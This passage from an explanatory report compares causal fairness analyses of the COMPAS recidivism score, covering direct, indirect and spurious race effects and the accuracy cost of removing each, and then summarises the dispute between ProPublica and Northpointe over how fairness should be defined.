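The range is also less informative than it seems. In Rho and colleagues' graph, race doesn't cause anything that affects the score, so the whole gap has to be spurious, and the method mostly puts a margin of error around the raw gap of 25.4 points. Plecko and Bareinboim's graph allows race to affect criminal records, so differences that arise this way count as indirect.

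Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect can still be harmful, because if the hidden cause is something like a defendant's postcode, an algorithm could infer it and use it against Black defendants. This concern is reasonable, but the estimate doesn't show that it happens.

The results for age and sex are even less precise. If people over 30 had been younger, the direct effect would have raised their chance of a high score by 3 to 45 percentage points. For sex, the ranges for the indirect and spurious effects both included zero.

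#### The cost of removing each effect

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) trained new models to predict reoffending and forced different effects of race to zero. They averaged the results over every order in which the effects could be removed.

| Effect removed | Reduction in group gap | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Not reported in the text | Negligible |
| Indirect | 5 points | About 12 points |
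| Spurious | 3 points | About 6 points |

Removing the direct effect barely reduces predictive performance, as we would expect if race has no direct effect on reoffending. Removing the indirect effect reduces performance much more because it restricts the use of criminal records. Chang and colleagues' best models had an AUC of about 74% on these records, compared with 50% for guessing, so a loss of 12 points would remove about half of the advantage over guessing.

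These figures help a developer who is considering a new model. They don't show how much accuracy COMPAS would lose, because the researchers didn't modify COMPAS.

### Facts and definitions

| Question | What the studies measure | Main assumption | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does COMPAS flag people who don't reoffend equally often? | COMPAS score and recorded reoffending | Arrests reflect offending equally well for both races | No: 45% of Black and 23% of White defendants |
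| Does a flag indicate the same risk? | COMPAS score and recorded reoffending | The same | Not quite: 55% of flagged Black and 49% of flagged White defendants reoffend |
| Can a short, readable model predict as well? | Researchers' models | Future defendants resemble those in the data | Yes, about as well |
| Does race directly affect the score? | COMPAS score | The data include every important input | Disputed |
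| Does race directly affect reoffending? | Recorded reoffending | The causal graph is correct | No detectable effect |

ProPublica and Northpointe accept nearly the same counts and disagree mainly about how to define fairness, which more data can't settle. ProPublica thinks people who don't reoffend should face the same risk of being flagged whatever their race, while Northpointe thinks people who are flagged should be equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

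If Northpointe published the formula, anyone could check how the score uses age, education and employment. That would largely resolve the factual dispute over whether the score penalises Black defendants directly. It wouldn't resolve whether arrests reflect offending equally well for both races, which is also a factual question.

The conflicting spurious effects involve both an empirical question and a moral and legal one. The Broward data alone can't show whether race affects people's criminal records. Even if everyone agreed on the causal graph, they would still have to decide whether a court should hold those records against people.
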